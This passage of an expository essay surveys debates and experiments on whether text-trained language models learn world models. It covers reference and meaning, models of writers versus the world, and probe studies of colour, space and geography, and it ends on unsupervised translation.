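His example is a text of 0s and 1s produced by two hidden rules. One rule makes the digits alternate, and the other picks each digit by tossing a fair coin. The rule in use can change at any point but usually stays the same. Suppose the latest digits have alternated, and the predictor gives the alternating rule a probability of 0.8. It then gives a further alternation a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the coin is producing the digits, the real probability is 0.5 and the predictor is far too confident. Its prediction is still not a mistake, because 0.9 is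 correct on average over all the occasions when the text looks like this. Reading more digits doesn't remove the doubt. If the rule has a 10% chance of changing at each step, the predictor can never justify more than 90% confidence about which rule will produce the next digit.

Corielli then gives the predictor a signal about the hidden rule, such as a retrieved document, the output of a tool or a person's check. A signal pointing to the coin changes which rule the predictor rates as more likely only if the signal's reliability exceeds the probability the predictor assigned to the wrong rule, here 0.8. A signal that is right 90% of the time lowers the probability of an alternation from 0.9 to about 0.65, and only a perfect signal lowers it to 0.5. The predictor must also have learned what the signal means. A retrieved document is itself text, however, so other texts can sometimes supply the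 information that a particular text lacks.

The argument for Sutskever's view requires only that texts contain usable clues to some unstated facts, not that they determine all of them. *I Predict Therefore I Am* gives a formal result that supports this view. The paper assumes that hidden concepts generate the tokens, and it allows different concepts to produce the same text. Under certain conditions, the representations that a network learns from next-token prediction then approximate the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the text. When the text doesn't settle which concepts produced it, such a network still represents how likely each possibility is, which is the most that any reader could infer from that text. The result depends on the assumption that discrete concepts generate text in this way, which greatly simplifies human writing.

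Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, think the problem is worse for dynamics, meaning how a situation changes when somebody acts. They too call text a lossy projection of the world. They argue that text alone underdetermines the dynamics because different situations can lead to similar wording, and that more text may not help unless the learner already favours some explanations over others. Real learners do have such preferences. Neural networks, for example, tend towards compact explanations, which supports Sutskever's argument, but the most compact explanation is not guaranteed to be true.

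Their own experiment doesn't show that text leaves the world underdetermined. They described a game called FLUX entirely in ordinary language, turned the rules into a simulator and used reinforcement learning to train agents in it. The agents won about 79% of their games, while language models playing from text won about 11%. Since the simulator came from the written rules, the text was enough to determine how the game works. The language models made invalid moves, lost track of the state of play and planned only a short way ahead, which are failures to use information that was in the text. The agents also had the advantage of practice.

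### Whether a model's words refer to anything

None of this puts the octopus in contact with a coconut. Even a predictor that estimates very well what people mean might be handling symbols that stand for nothing to it. Several philosophers and cognitive scientists have replied that this standard is too demanding.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that the octopus test assumes that reference, the link between a word and the things it stands for, determines meaning. In their view, meaning comes largely from conceptual role, which is how a concept relates to other concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with "justice", "prime number" and "quark". Nobody has learned these concepts by looking at examples of them, and text is full of information about how they relate to others. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that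 language models probably capture important aspects of meaning. They add that settling the question requires examining how a model's internal states relate to each other, because its training data and objective are not enough to decide it.

This reply works better for "prime number" than for "coconut". A text-only system could know that a prime has exactly two divisors and find new primes, which is most of what understanding the concept involves. It could also know that coconuts grow on palms and have hard shells, but this would help it recognise a coconut only if it could already recognise palms or hardness. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that even inferentialism, the theory that a word's meaning lies in the inferences people make with it, requires some interaction with the world, such as pointing at an animal and saying "this is a cat". Relations among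 words might still determine which things the words refer to if the pattern of relations is distinctive enough, and experiments can test this.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) accept that words need to refer to things but deny that each speaker needs contact with those things. As *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises their argument, people can talk about the mathematician Peano or the Andromeda galaxy without having perceived either, because they belong to a community in which these names have a history of use. A language model learns from that community's writing, so its words may inherit their reference in much the same way.

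Whether a model belongs to the community in the relevant sense is disputable. A parrot that repeats "Andromeda" presumably doesn't refer to the galaxy, and defenders of the argument have to explain what a model does that the parrot doesn't. Cheng and Cotterell cite a reply to Mandelkern and Linzen by Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy (2026), described in its title as an "internalist rejoinder." Internalists hold that meaning depends on what is in a speaker's mind, not on a relation between words and external things. On this view, a history of use in the community can't by itself give a model's words meaning, because the model needs internal structures of the right kind. Piantadosi and Hill also look for meaning inside the system, so internalism doesn't necessarily count against language models.

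In a 2022 survey conducted before ChatGPT's release and cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of the natural language processing researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Establishing that a model's words refer to real things would still leave the world underdetermined. If a model's word "Andromeda" refers to the galaxy, its sentences about Andromeda are about the real galaxy, but they may still be false. Bender and Koller warn against confusing a speaker's intention with the truth about the world, since speakers can be mistaken or dishonest. In Cheng and Cotterell's theorem, too, meaning is whatever the speaker intended. A predictor that correctly recovered every intended meaning would still have to determine how much of what people meant was true.

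## The view that a text predictor models people writing

A text predictor may not need to work out whether what people write is true. Someone who believes that the earth is flat will write what follows from that belief, so a predictor does better by modelling the belief than by modelling the earth. Several researchers argue for reasons like this that text predictors learn about people writing, and about the world only as people describe it. They disagree about whose thinking a network models and how much it also learns about the world.

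### Predicting speech and predicting events

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, stated this view bluntly in Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*. Patel had suggested that a network can't emulate trillions of tokens of internet text without building a world model. Sutton replied that language models mimic people, who are the ones with a model of the world. He said a world model would let a system predict what will happen, whereas language models can only "predict what a person would say".

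Sutton also argued that language models lack what he calls ground truth. An animal predicts what will happen, then sees what does happen, and the result corrects it. A chatbot, he said, has no real expectation about a user's reply and won't change if the reply is unexpected. Patel answered that one can ask the model what the user is likely to say. He also pointed out that a model working on a maths problem often drops a failing approach and starts again, and that next-token prediction itself means predicting what comes next and updating on the surprise. Sutton rejected this last point because he regards the next token as an action, which is what the model should say, rather than the world's response to it.

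That description fits a chatbot in use better than a predictor in training. During training, the next word comes from a text that somebody else wrote, so it is an observation, and the log loss measures how surprising it was given the model's prediction. Sutton is right that the parameters normally stay fixed afterwards, and that the training text doesn't show the network the consequences of its own actions. But we can't infer from either fact what the network learned during training.

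He is still right that the network observes only what people wrote, but how much this matters depends on the text. The results section in Yudkowsky's example depends on what the scientists found, but the network may need to know only the speakers' opinions to predict the next line of a political quarrel.

### Inferring the writer

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, explains how a network could come to model a writer. He borrows a standard account of action, in which a writer has beliefs B about the state of the world and desires D about how it should be. These lead to an intention I to communicate something, and the intention leads to an utterance U. The probability of an utterance is then

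P(U) = Σ P(U | I) × P(I | B, D) × P(B, D),

where the sum runs over all possible beliefs, desires and intentions. Training shows the network only the utterances. But most documents are fairly coherent, so the beginning of a document contains clues to its writer's beliefs and aims, and these affect the rest. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes this, so the predictor can't rely on having seen the sentence before. It has to estimate what else such a person would believe.

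Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia with equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where the sets contradict each other. Each article consists of ten propositions that its author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without author labels. A linear probe on the network's internal state at the fifth token then identified the author's type with 98% accuracy.

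We can estimate the best possible accuracy by assuming that the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, and that each token is one proposition. An A-type author always chooses from set A, while an O-type author does so half the time. If the first five propositions all come from set A, the odds that the author is A-type rather than O-type are 2⁵ to 1, or 32 to 1. The best possible reader is wrong only when an O-type author chooses all five from the same set. This happens in one sixteenth of O-type articles, or one forty-eighth of all articles, so the best possible accuracy is 97.9%. On these assumptions, the network had extracted practically all the information in the text about its author.

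The network also used this information. When Andreas set its starting state to the average for A-type articles, it generated A-type text 89% of the time.

This network models the writers but has no view of the facts. If the two sets disagree about whether cats are mammals, it will continue an article either way, depending on who seems to be writing. Andreas concludes that beliefs belong to the individual writers a network models, and that we shouldn't expect a network trained on writers who disagree to have beliefs of its own. Unlike his artificial writers, real writers have beliefs that depend partly on a world they share.

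Andreas claims only that real language models sometimes form partial and approximate representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions. He begins with a failure by a version of GPT-3, which produced a passage no coherent author would write. The narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, and then recalls that she always made it for them in childhood.

One experiment Andreas cites also shows how hard it is to distinguish a model of beliefs from a model of facts. He and two colleagues gave language models descriptions of simple laboratory procedures and found that probes could recover the states of objects from the models' internal states. When they edited these internal states so that a full beaker became empty, the models never generated an instruction to pour it out. Andreas presents this as evidence that the models represent beliefs, but it is equally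 good evidence that they represent the beaker's actual state.

### The predictor and its characters

The essay *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Janus, distinguishes the network from the characters whose words it generates. Janus calls the network a simulator and the characters simulacra, and compares the simulator to the laws of physics. Those laws govern a student taking an exam, but the student's wrong answers aren't evidence of a flaw in the laws. Similarly, log loss rewards realistic text, including the mistakes people often make, so a language model's wrong answer may reflect only the character it is simulating and not a limit of the network.

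Janus thinks that networks model more than just people. Some tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, report facts rather than carry out anybody's plan, and learning to predict them improves the network's model of the world. According to Janus, the network learns a general rule for how the situations in texts develop, which it can also apply to situations that never occurred. Janus accepts that a couple of pages severely underdetermine the process that produced them, and suggests that a simulation can fill in details as it needs them. Janus's essay is therefore closer to Sutskever's position than Andreas's paper is.

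The distinction is a reason not to infer too much from failures, but it also makes the view hard to refute, because one can blame any false answer on the character. A fairer test is to change the preceding text so that it calls for a better-informed character, and see whether the answers improve.

Yudkowsky ended *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* by denying that these networks are simulators. He thought that, in guessing "mongo", working out exactly who is speaking is harder than simulating that person. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, agreed in a comment that picking a person and then simulating them is probably a bad description of what the network does. But he thought much of its ability might still come from copying how people think.

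### A community's picture of the world

A network might instead model what a whole community knows. In *Generative Emergent Communication*, Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025) distinguish two meanings of "world model". One is the subjective model that an animal or person builds by perceiving and acting, which a network that has never perceived anything could hardly have. The other is an objective body of knowledge about things and their relations, but it is equally unclear how a network without access to the world could acquire that. They propose that the network's knowledge comes from the subjective models of countless people, combined through language, and only appears objective.

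Taniguchi and colleagues describe this pooling as a code. People turn their experience into language, and the network turns that language into its own internal states. They argue that a network that predicts language well must reproduce the relations among people's concepts, because only language passes from people to the network. They point to a well-known result about embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a model. Subtracting "UK" from "London" and adding "France" gives a list close to the one for "Paris".

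A table of associations can also predict some text, so "must" is too strong. Taniguchi and colleagues acknowledge there is little direct evidence for their hypothesis. The Paris example doesn't favour it over Sutskever's view, because Paris is to France as London is to the UK both in the world and in people's minds.

An appendix to *I Predict Therefore I Am* similarly proposes that language models mimic people's highly compressed, abstract model of the world. People reason with tools such as numbers and ignore almost everything else. The appendix cites an estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion. It suggests that language models work so well partly because people have already compressed the world into abstractions they find useful.

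But the compression doesn't show that what remains is only about people. A road map leaves out almost everything about a country but still shows its roads. The paper's theorem about hidden concepts doesn't support that conclusion either, because it applies to whatever concepts generate the text, whether they concern minds or things.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, think it is a mistake to treat language models as intelligent agents. They compare them with libraries, markets and bureaucracies. A market price summarises the knowledge and decisions of many people, and buyers can use it without knowing the details. A language model similarly summarises what people have written and lets others reorganise it. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job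 applicants. Shalizi (2025), one of the four authors, describes language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

This is mainly a claim about the role these models have in society, which a network could fill with or without a world model. The comparison with prices even suggests that a summary of human decisions can carry information about things as well as people. If frost destroys much of the coffee crop, the price rises, and a buyer who hasn't heard about the frost can tell that coffee has become scarcer relative to demand. The buyer can't tell from the price alone whether frost or a new fashion for coffee caused the rise, so the example also illustrates underdetermination.

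Farrell and colleagues' one claim about the networks themselves is that they hallucinate because "they have no conception of truth and falsity". Researchers can test this with probes and interventions on true and false statements.

### Writers and their surroundings

The main reply to this view is that a predictor can't model writers well without modelling some of the world around them. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), argue that human behaviour isn't well defined without an environment, and that what people write depends strongly on their environment. They therefore find it implausible that large language models simulate only the author of a text. They compare the whole process that turns events into training data to a camera, and a good predictor needs to model both the camera and what is in front of it. The camera plays the same role as the observation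 function α in Li and colleagues' scheme.

On this view, each additional part of the world that a network models improves its predictions by less. The network will therefore probably represent the writer's immediate surroundings in the most detail, and distant things that have little influence on the text only roughly.

Suppose a sailor writes in her diary on Monday that the barometer is falling fast but that she expects a quiet week. A predictor that modeled her mind perfectly, but not the weather, would predict a quiet entry for Tuesday. One that modeled what a falling barometer means for the weather would give a high probability to an entry about a storm. Sutton's contrast between what will happen and what a person would say doesn't hold here, because what the sailor writes on Tuesday depends on what happens overnight.

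Information about the person also helps a predictor to infer what has happened. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model given text saying that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. With little information about him, the model might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. If it also has the information that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might treat an earthquake as a possible reason for the move.

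The critics can answer that writers respond to their beliefs about their surroundings. If the sailor misreads the barometer, what she writes next will follow from the misreading. But people's beliefs about everyday things are mostly correct, and a network that models a correct belief also tracks the fact, so it has a world model under Li and colleagues' definition. A probe can distinguish a model of the writer from a model of the world only when the writer is mistaken, lying or making something up.

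Even a network that represents both the belief and the fact will normally continue the text in line with the belief. Hubinger and colleagues mention a similar problem with a real camera guarding a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, the correct prediction of the picture may be the same as if the diamond were still there. A predictor may therefore represent facts about the world that its output doesn't reveal.

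### In order to predict people, or via predicting them

In his comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano also asked whether a network does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting it. In the first case, the network uses something it understands about the world to predict the text. In the second, it has learned to copy the steps of reasoning that people write down, and those steps lead it to correct conclusions for the same reasons they work for people.

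He suggested comparing a model's direct prediction of how a news story will turn out with its prediction of a person thinking step by step about the same story. Suppose the story is about striking dockworkers who will vote tomorrow on a pay offer. It mentions that their strike fund is almost empty and that they narrowly rejected the previous offer.

A network that thinks in order to predict people might immediately assign acceptance a probability of 80%. It could also write a column in the voice of a careless journalist who overlooks the strike fund and predicts rejection. If the text then moved on to the next day's news, the network would still assign acceptance about 80%, because it models the column as having no effect on the vote.

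A network that thinks by predicting people might at first give acceptance a probability of only 50%. It would raise this to 80% after writing out the thoughts of a sensible analyst who notices the strike fund. If it wrote the careless journalist's column instead, its prediction for the next day's news would shift towards rejection.

Christiano expected each method to be better in some ways. Direct prediction can draw on tacit knowledge of news stories that people lack, but he thought copying human steps of reasoning was generally the more useful way to apply these models to valuable work. A sufficiently good predictor would gain almost nothing from the human steps. However, he expected AI to transform the world well before predictors became that good, so which method works better would remain an empirical question.

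If a network answers better after writing out its reasoning, that isn't enough to show that it depends on imitating people, because writing more tokens also gives it more computation. Researchers can control for this by having it write the same number of uninformative tokens instead, or by putting a mistake into the reasoning and checking whether the prediction changes to match. They should also run this test on a base model rather than an assistant.

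### Where the three views part

Some of these disagreements are about the meaning of words such as "understanding", but others lead to different expectations. For example, Alaswad and colleagues expect world models learned from text to be stronger on abstract relations and causes than on exact quantities and perception. The table lists the main disputes and the evidence that could help settle them.

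| Point in dispute | How the views differ | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the world text preserves | Sutskever expects a good predictor to recover a great deal. The underdetermination critics expect large gaps, especially where writers leave the context unstated. | Comparisons of what text-only models represent about colour, space and sound with physical measurements and human perception |
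| Whether relations among words can determine what the words refer to | Bender and Koller say that a learner needs something besides form. Their opponents think that a distinctive enough pattern of relations could do the job. | Attempts to match two languages, or text and images, without any example pairs |
| Whether naming the culprit in a detective novel requires understanding the crime | Sutskever treats a correct guess as a sign of understanding. A network that models writers could guess from the habits of mystery authors. | Stories in which the clues point to one suspect and the conventions of the genre to another |
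| What a network represents when writers err, invent or disagree | Sutskever's view suggests internal states that track the facts. Andreas's account suggests states that track what each writer believes. | Probes and interventions on false, fictional and conflicting texts |
| Whether a predictor can know more than the writers did | Yudkowsky sees no ceiling at the human level. A network that only copies human reasoning would find it harder to go beyond that level. | Predictions of real outcomes that the writers of the training text didn't know |

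## How much of colour, space and the senses can be recovered from text

A network trained only on text can judge which colours look alike. In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, a conversation with Huang, Sutskever says that such a network will know that red is more similar to orange than to blue, and that blue is more similar to purple than to yellow. He explains that visual information "slowly leaks in through text". A person hears only a billion or two words in a lifetime and so depends heavily on other sources, above all vision. A network can learn from trillions of words, which may make it easier to learn facts that are hard to learn from a few billion.

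Sutskever seems to reject the idea that some things are impossible to learn from text. He prefers to think of an exchange rate between words and images. If he is right, text-only models should gain sensory knowledge as they train on more text, quickly for some properties and slowly for others. But he also says that a network trained on images will learn additional things "which are not captured in text", and no amount of text can teach those.

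### Colours and directions

The order of the main colours is fairly easy to recover from text, since people write "orange-red" much more readily than "orange-blue". The distances between many colours are harder to recover. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared text-only models' embeddings of colour terms with the positions of the same colours in CIELAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match how different two colours look to people. They compared the two sets of distances and also fitted a simple mapping from the embeddings to the colour space. The two structures corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. This fits earlier findings that people communicate warm colours more efficiently, so text may best preserve the structure of the colours that people describe best.

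Web pages also contain tables that pair colour names with numerical codes, so a model could have memorised some of the answers. Patel and Pavlick (2022) designed a test to rule this out in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*. They described small worlds in text to GPT-2 and GPT-3. In some, a grid of 0s contained a single 1, and the model had to name its position with a word such as "left" or "northeast". In others, the model had to name a colour from a code for the amounts of red, green and blue light in it. The prompt began with solved examples that covered only some of the directions or colours. A model might see examples of north and east and then have to recognise south, or see the main colours and some shades of red and then have to recognise navy blue.

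Patel and Pavlick then rotated the worlds, so that every name pointed to the wrong place but the relations among the names stayed the same. They compare this to being lost in the woods. If someone tells you that east is north, you will conclude that west is south, because you know how the directions relate. A model that uses these relations should do as well in a rotated world as in the true one, but one that has memorised the codes should do worse.

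They also scrambled the worlds by assigning names to positions at random, as a control for other ways of getting the right answers. In a scrambled world, learning where north and east are doesn't help a model work out where south is, so a model that depends on relations should fail. If it did equally well there, its success in the other worlds would have to come from something else, such as learning the format of the examples and guessing a suitable word. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-3's first answers for words that were not in the examples.

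| Words to recognise | True world | Rotated worlds | Scrambled world | Guessing among the words of the domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial terms, such as "left" | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | Under 1% |

GPT-3 did almost as well in the rotated worlds as in the true one and much worse in the scrambled one, as expected if it was using relations learned from text. The GPT-2 models, with at most 1.5 billion parameters against GPT-3's 175 billion, scored close to chance on directions. But even GPT-3 got at least 70% of its first answers wrong, although the scoring was lenient enough to accept "red" for "deep tuscan red". With three attempts, it reached 60% on compass directions and 34% on colours. Many of its mistakes were near misses, such as "maroon" for "dark red".

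The result suggests that if someone showed Bender and Koller's octopus a few objects and named them, the relations it had learned from the cable could help it identify others. The rotated worlds show that it would need those first few objects because relations alone are not enough. The relations among "north", "south", "east" and "west" fit a rotated compass as well as the real one, so something else has to establish which way is north.

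### Maps from newspapers

Researchers recovered geography from text before large language models existed. *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (Louwerse and Zwaan, 2009) tested whether cities near each other appear in similar contexts. The study used 50 large American cities and a sample of three to five million words from each of three newspapers. Latent semantic analysis gave each city a list of 300 numbers, based on which words appeared in which paragraphs. A second technique then arranged the cities on a plane so that those with similar lists lay close together. Neither step used the cities' geographic coordinates.

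For the *Wall Street Journal*, positions along one axis of the plane correlated with longitude at 0.61, and positions along the other correlated with latitude at 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlations for the *New York Times* and *Los Angeles Times* were between 0.29 and 0.44. These maps are crude. When 28 students at the University of Memphis marked the same cities on a blank sheet, the cities' average positions correlated with longitude at 0.81 and latitude at 0.83, though the students had presumably also seen maps.

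How often a newspaper mentioned a city correlated more strongly with the city's population (0.61 to 0.85) than the students' estimates did (0.51). Writers mention big cities more often without meaning to convey their size, and this is the kind of indirect information Sutskever has in mind.

The map's errors also depended on where the newspaper was published. The *Los Angeles Times* produced larger errors for western cities than the two New York papers did, and smaller errors for the Midwest and Northeast. Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a correct map from one with north and south swapped, because it finds only which cities belong near each other.

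The estimates were crude partly because of the method. *Grounding the ungrounded* (2014) found that other ways of counting which words occur together improved them. According to *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, traditional methods need city names to appear together, but a model that stores individual instances of language use can rebuild a map regardless of how often they do. Such methods also work on the places in novels.

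### Maps inside language models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a much larger map inside Llama-2, a family of base models trained on text. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places around the world and recorded the internal states at the last token of each name. They trained a linear probe to compute latitude and longitude from these states and tested it on places left out of its training. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and for the dates of people, artworks and news stories.

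The measure of success, R², is the share of the variation in the true coordinates or dates that the probe's predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average.

| What the probe predicts | R² with 7 billion parameters | R² with 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Locations of places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Locations of places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.864 |
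| Locations of places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Years in which historical figures died | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 |

A model could achieve high worldwide scores like these without representing distance. Suppose its internal states record only which country each place is in. Because the researchers train the probe on real coordinates, it can learn where France is and predict the middle of France for every French place. The predictions would look like a map of the world, but the probe would have learned the countries' locations from its training coordinates, not from the model.

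Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by removing one country at a time from the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the error as the share of all places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself, which would be 50% at random. For the largest model, the average error rose from 7% to 16% when a place's country was left out of the training data. The probe tended to put the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the others but not at the right coordinates. This suggests that the model has some information about how countries lie relative to one another, and that the probe has to learn how to convert the model's scheme into latitude and longitude. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence, because the model might instead record which region larger than a country each place belongs to.

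With a whole borough left out, the error for New York City reached 43%, which is not much better than chance. The model evidently has a reasonable map of the world but a very poor one of the city, whose schools and bridges appear in far fewer texts.

### Whether counting words is enough

A place name often occurs near words for the local language, food, weather and politicians, so the names of neighbouring places occur near many of the same words. If these associations are enough to produce a map, a probe's success doesn't show that the network has built one. In *World Properties without World Models*, Elan Barenholtz tested this objection by repeating Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis with static word embeddings instead of a language model. These embeddings give each word a single list of numbers, computed from the words that occur near it, which stays the same in every sentence. For a name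 of several words, he averaged the words' embeddings.

Probes on these lists predicted the places' coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and historical figures' year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Llama-2 did much better, mostly by assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. No method ordered places well within a country or people well within a century.

The averages are at a disadvantage because they don't distinguish between places or people that share a name. Barenholtz therefore also tried embeddings of Wikipedia articles, which summarise the words around links to an article and the other articles it is linked with. These embeddings involve no processing of the name in context, but they did as well as Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model, on coordinates and as well as the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on years of death.

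*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains why word counts produce maps. It starts from the premise that the number of times two places or dates occur together depends mainly on the distance between them. In an idealised example, the count for any two months depends only on the number of steps between them around the year. Word-embedding methods in effect break a table of such counts into its strongest patterns. When the table has this symmetry and the counts fall smoothly with distance, the strongest patterns, apart from a constant, are the slow waves cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12), where m is the month, numbered from 0 to 11. Plotting each month at these two values puts them on a circle.

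Similarly, historical dates form a curved line and places form a curved sheet. Higher-frequency waves add detail that a linear probe can use to read off coordinates. The paper proves its results for word embeddings and finds that the predictions also hold for larger language models. The shapes persist even when the counts are considerably disturbed, so a map doesn't depend on any particular sentence about where a city is.

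This weakens the claim that the network built a model of the world in any demanding sense. Li and colleagues say more work is needed to show that Gurnee and Tegmark's maps count as learned, because word counts already contain a rough linear model of geography.

But the same evidence strengthens the claim that text contains a map. The static embeddings were trained only on text, so their geographic information must have come from what people write. Critics who attribute the probe results to word associations are in effect accepting that text contains a map.

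Even if the objection is right, the network has learned something. The counts come from billions of words, while a network asked about a city receives only its name, which the tokenizer often splits into pieces. Pythia's tokenizer split 97% of the names Barenholtz used. The network must therefore have stored the associations during training and combined the pieces of the name to retrieve them. It is doubtful whether it has learned anything about distance or direction beyond those associations. Tasks that require it to use a map are better evidence on this than a probe.

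### Taking another point of view

In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) described 100 simulated homes in eight languages and asked 13 language models increasingly difficult questions about them. The easiest were about single facts, such as the state of an object. Others required the model to convert directions to a particular viewpoint, work out what had changed after some actions, or write out the objects in the home and their relations as a structured list.

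Scores fell sharply on questions about viewpoint. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered about 89% of the simple questions correctly but about 23% of the viewpoint questions. Whenever a model got more than 40% of the simple questions right in a language, its viewpoint score was less than half as high. Scores partly recovered on the later tasks, so a steady increase in difficulty does not fully explain the drop. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised DeepSeek's viewpoint score by 32 percentage points but lowered that of Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, by 16.

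People did no better than the models when they received only the text, so these failures may not show that text can't convey space. In a pilot study, native speakers scored 0% on the viewpoint questions in all eight languages and about 41% on the questions about changes. Pan and colleagues conclude that the task is difficult because it requires holding a described scene in working memory, not because language models are defective. Guessing among a few directions would normally score above zero, so the wording or the required form of the answers may also have contributed.

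Either way, the test measures how well a reader uses a description, not how much information the description contains. The descriptions came from simulated homes with known layouts, so a program with the layout can work out every answer. Several of the models had also learned from images but still did poorly. Pan and colleagues did not test models trained to reason at length, which are the most likely to keep track of a turning viewpoint.

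### Smell, touch and movement

Colour and geography suit text unusually well, because people have many words for both and both have a simple spatial structure. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on a wider range of features, using human ratings of about 4,400 words. Some ratings had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant or emotionally arousing a word is. Others measured how strongly people experience what a word refers to through a sense such as smell or touch, or through actions with a part of the body such as the hands or feet.

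The models' ratings were closest to people's for non-sensory qualities, less close for sensory ones and least close for movement. Models also trained on images matched people's visual ratings more closely. This supports Sutskever's point that images add something, though models with and without images usually differ in other ways too. The results also suggest that text is the poorest substitute for experience when it comes to movement. People who can ride a bicycle, for example, rarely describe what their muscles do, and most of them couldn't.

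Researchers have reported promising results for taste, touch, smell and sound in recent language models, so a poor match in one set of ratings doesn't mean that text contains nothing about these senses. Barenholtz used static embeddings to separate sentences about pain, such as "The knife slices into my finger", from sentences about fear, sadness or painless sensations. A randomly chosen pain sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen control in 85% to 88% of comparisons. Writers describe painful situations in distinctive words, and a system can learn from those words which situations hurt. This test doesn't measure the harder task of predicting how two unfamiliar pains would compare.

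People also leave out what their readers already know. The phrase "green banana" is more common in text than "yellow banana", because a banana's colour is worth mentioning mainly when it is unusual. A system that relied on these counts would get the typical colour wrong, and more text of the same kind would reinforce the error. A better predictor could correct it if it learned from other texts that bananas turn yellow as they ripen, or that writers tend to mention what is unusual.

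### Whether more text closes the gap

Text best preserves relations between things that people often compare or mention together, such as similar colours, neighbouring countries and people of the same century. It preserves much less about exact positions, individual streets and how a movement feels. If more text can make up for missing sensory experience, as Sutskever suggests, it should also improve what a model learns about these.

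There is some evidence that learning from more text makes a model's maps more accurate. Llama-2's maps were much more accurate than Pythia's, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama-2 learned from 2 trillion tokens and Pythia from 300 billion. But the two families also differ in other respects. Within the Llama-2 family, going from 7 to 70 billion parameters reduced the unexplained variation by about a quarter for world coordinates, 18% for New York City and 42% for news headlines. All the Llama-2 models learned from the same amount of text, so the smaller ones had missed information that was in it.

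More text also doesn't help much if the method extracts little from it. Louwerse and Zwaan repeated their study on a trillion words of text, about 250,000 times more than in their newspaper samples, but only counted how often two cities appeared within four or five words of each other. The correlations were 0.36 with longitude and 0.32 with latitude, no better than those from the newspapers.

How much more a model can learn from additional text depends on the kind of fact. A school in Queens may be obscure, but people write about its address, its bus routes and nearby shops, so more writing about Queens would help a model locate it. But more text can't reveal which shade someone meant by "darkish red" if those two words are the only record of it.

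## Matching two languages without a dictionary

Tests of how much text preserves about colours and places usually give the model or the probe some correct answers to learn from. Researchers who try to match two languages without a dictionary give their program none. It receives large amounts of English and Spanish text, neither a translation of the other, and has to work out that "dog" corresponds to "perro".

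If a program can match words across two languages better than chance without a dictionary, the two collections of text must have some structure in common. That structure may come from the world the speakers share. Dogs bark and chase cats in both Madrid and Manchester, so "dog" and "perro" occur near words with corresponding meanings. But English and Spanish speakers also have the same kind of mind and often write about the same subjects, and either fact could produce common structure.

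### Distribution matching

Sutskever worked on this problem several years before he told Huang that text is a projection of the world. Sutskever, Jozefowicz and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Principled Unsupervised Learning*, considered a function F that turns one kind of data into another, such as English sentences into French ones. Developers normally train F on pairs of sentences with the same meaning. Without pairs, they can still require that

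distribution of F(x) = distribution of y,

where x is an English sentence and y a French one. If people say the same sorts of things in both languages, a perfect translator meets this condition, because its translations of ordinary English read like ordinary French.

Sutskever and colleagues acknowledged that some wrong functions also meet the condition. If the only outputs are "yes" and "no" and both are equally common, a function that swaps them also meets it. They argued that the condition becomes much more informative when there are a huge number of possible outputs. A translator that swapped "hot" and "cold" throughout would produce French in which people put on coats because it is hot, which is rare in real French text.

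Their method perfectly solved simple ciphers, in which two similar texts used different symbols for the same letters or words. It failed to match words in English and Spanish books, which differed in more than their symbols. In another experiment, they replaced each letter of *The Origin of Species* with a digit, then each digit with a handwritten picture of it. A network couldn't reliably learn to read the pictures using only information about which sequences of digits were common. It misread 72% of digits when also given two labelled pictures, and 4.7% when given four.

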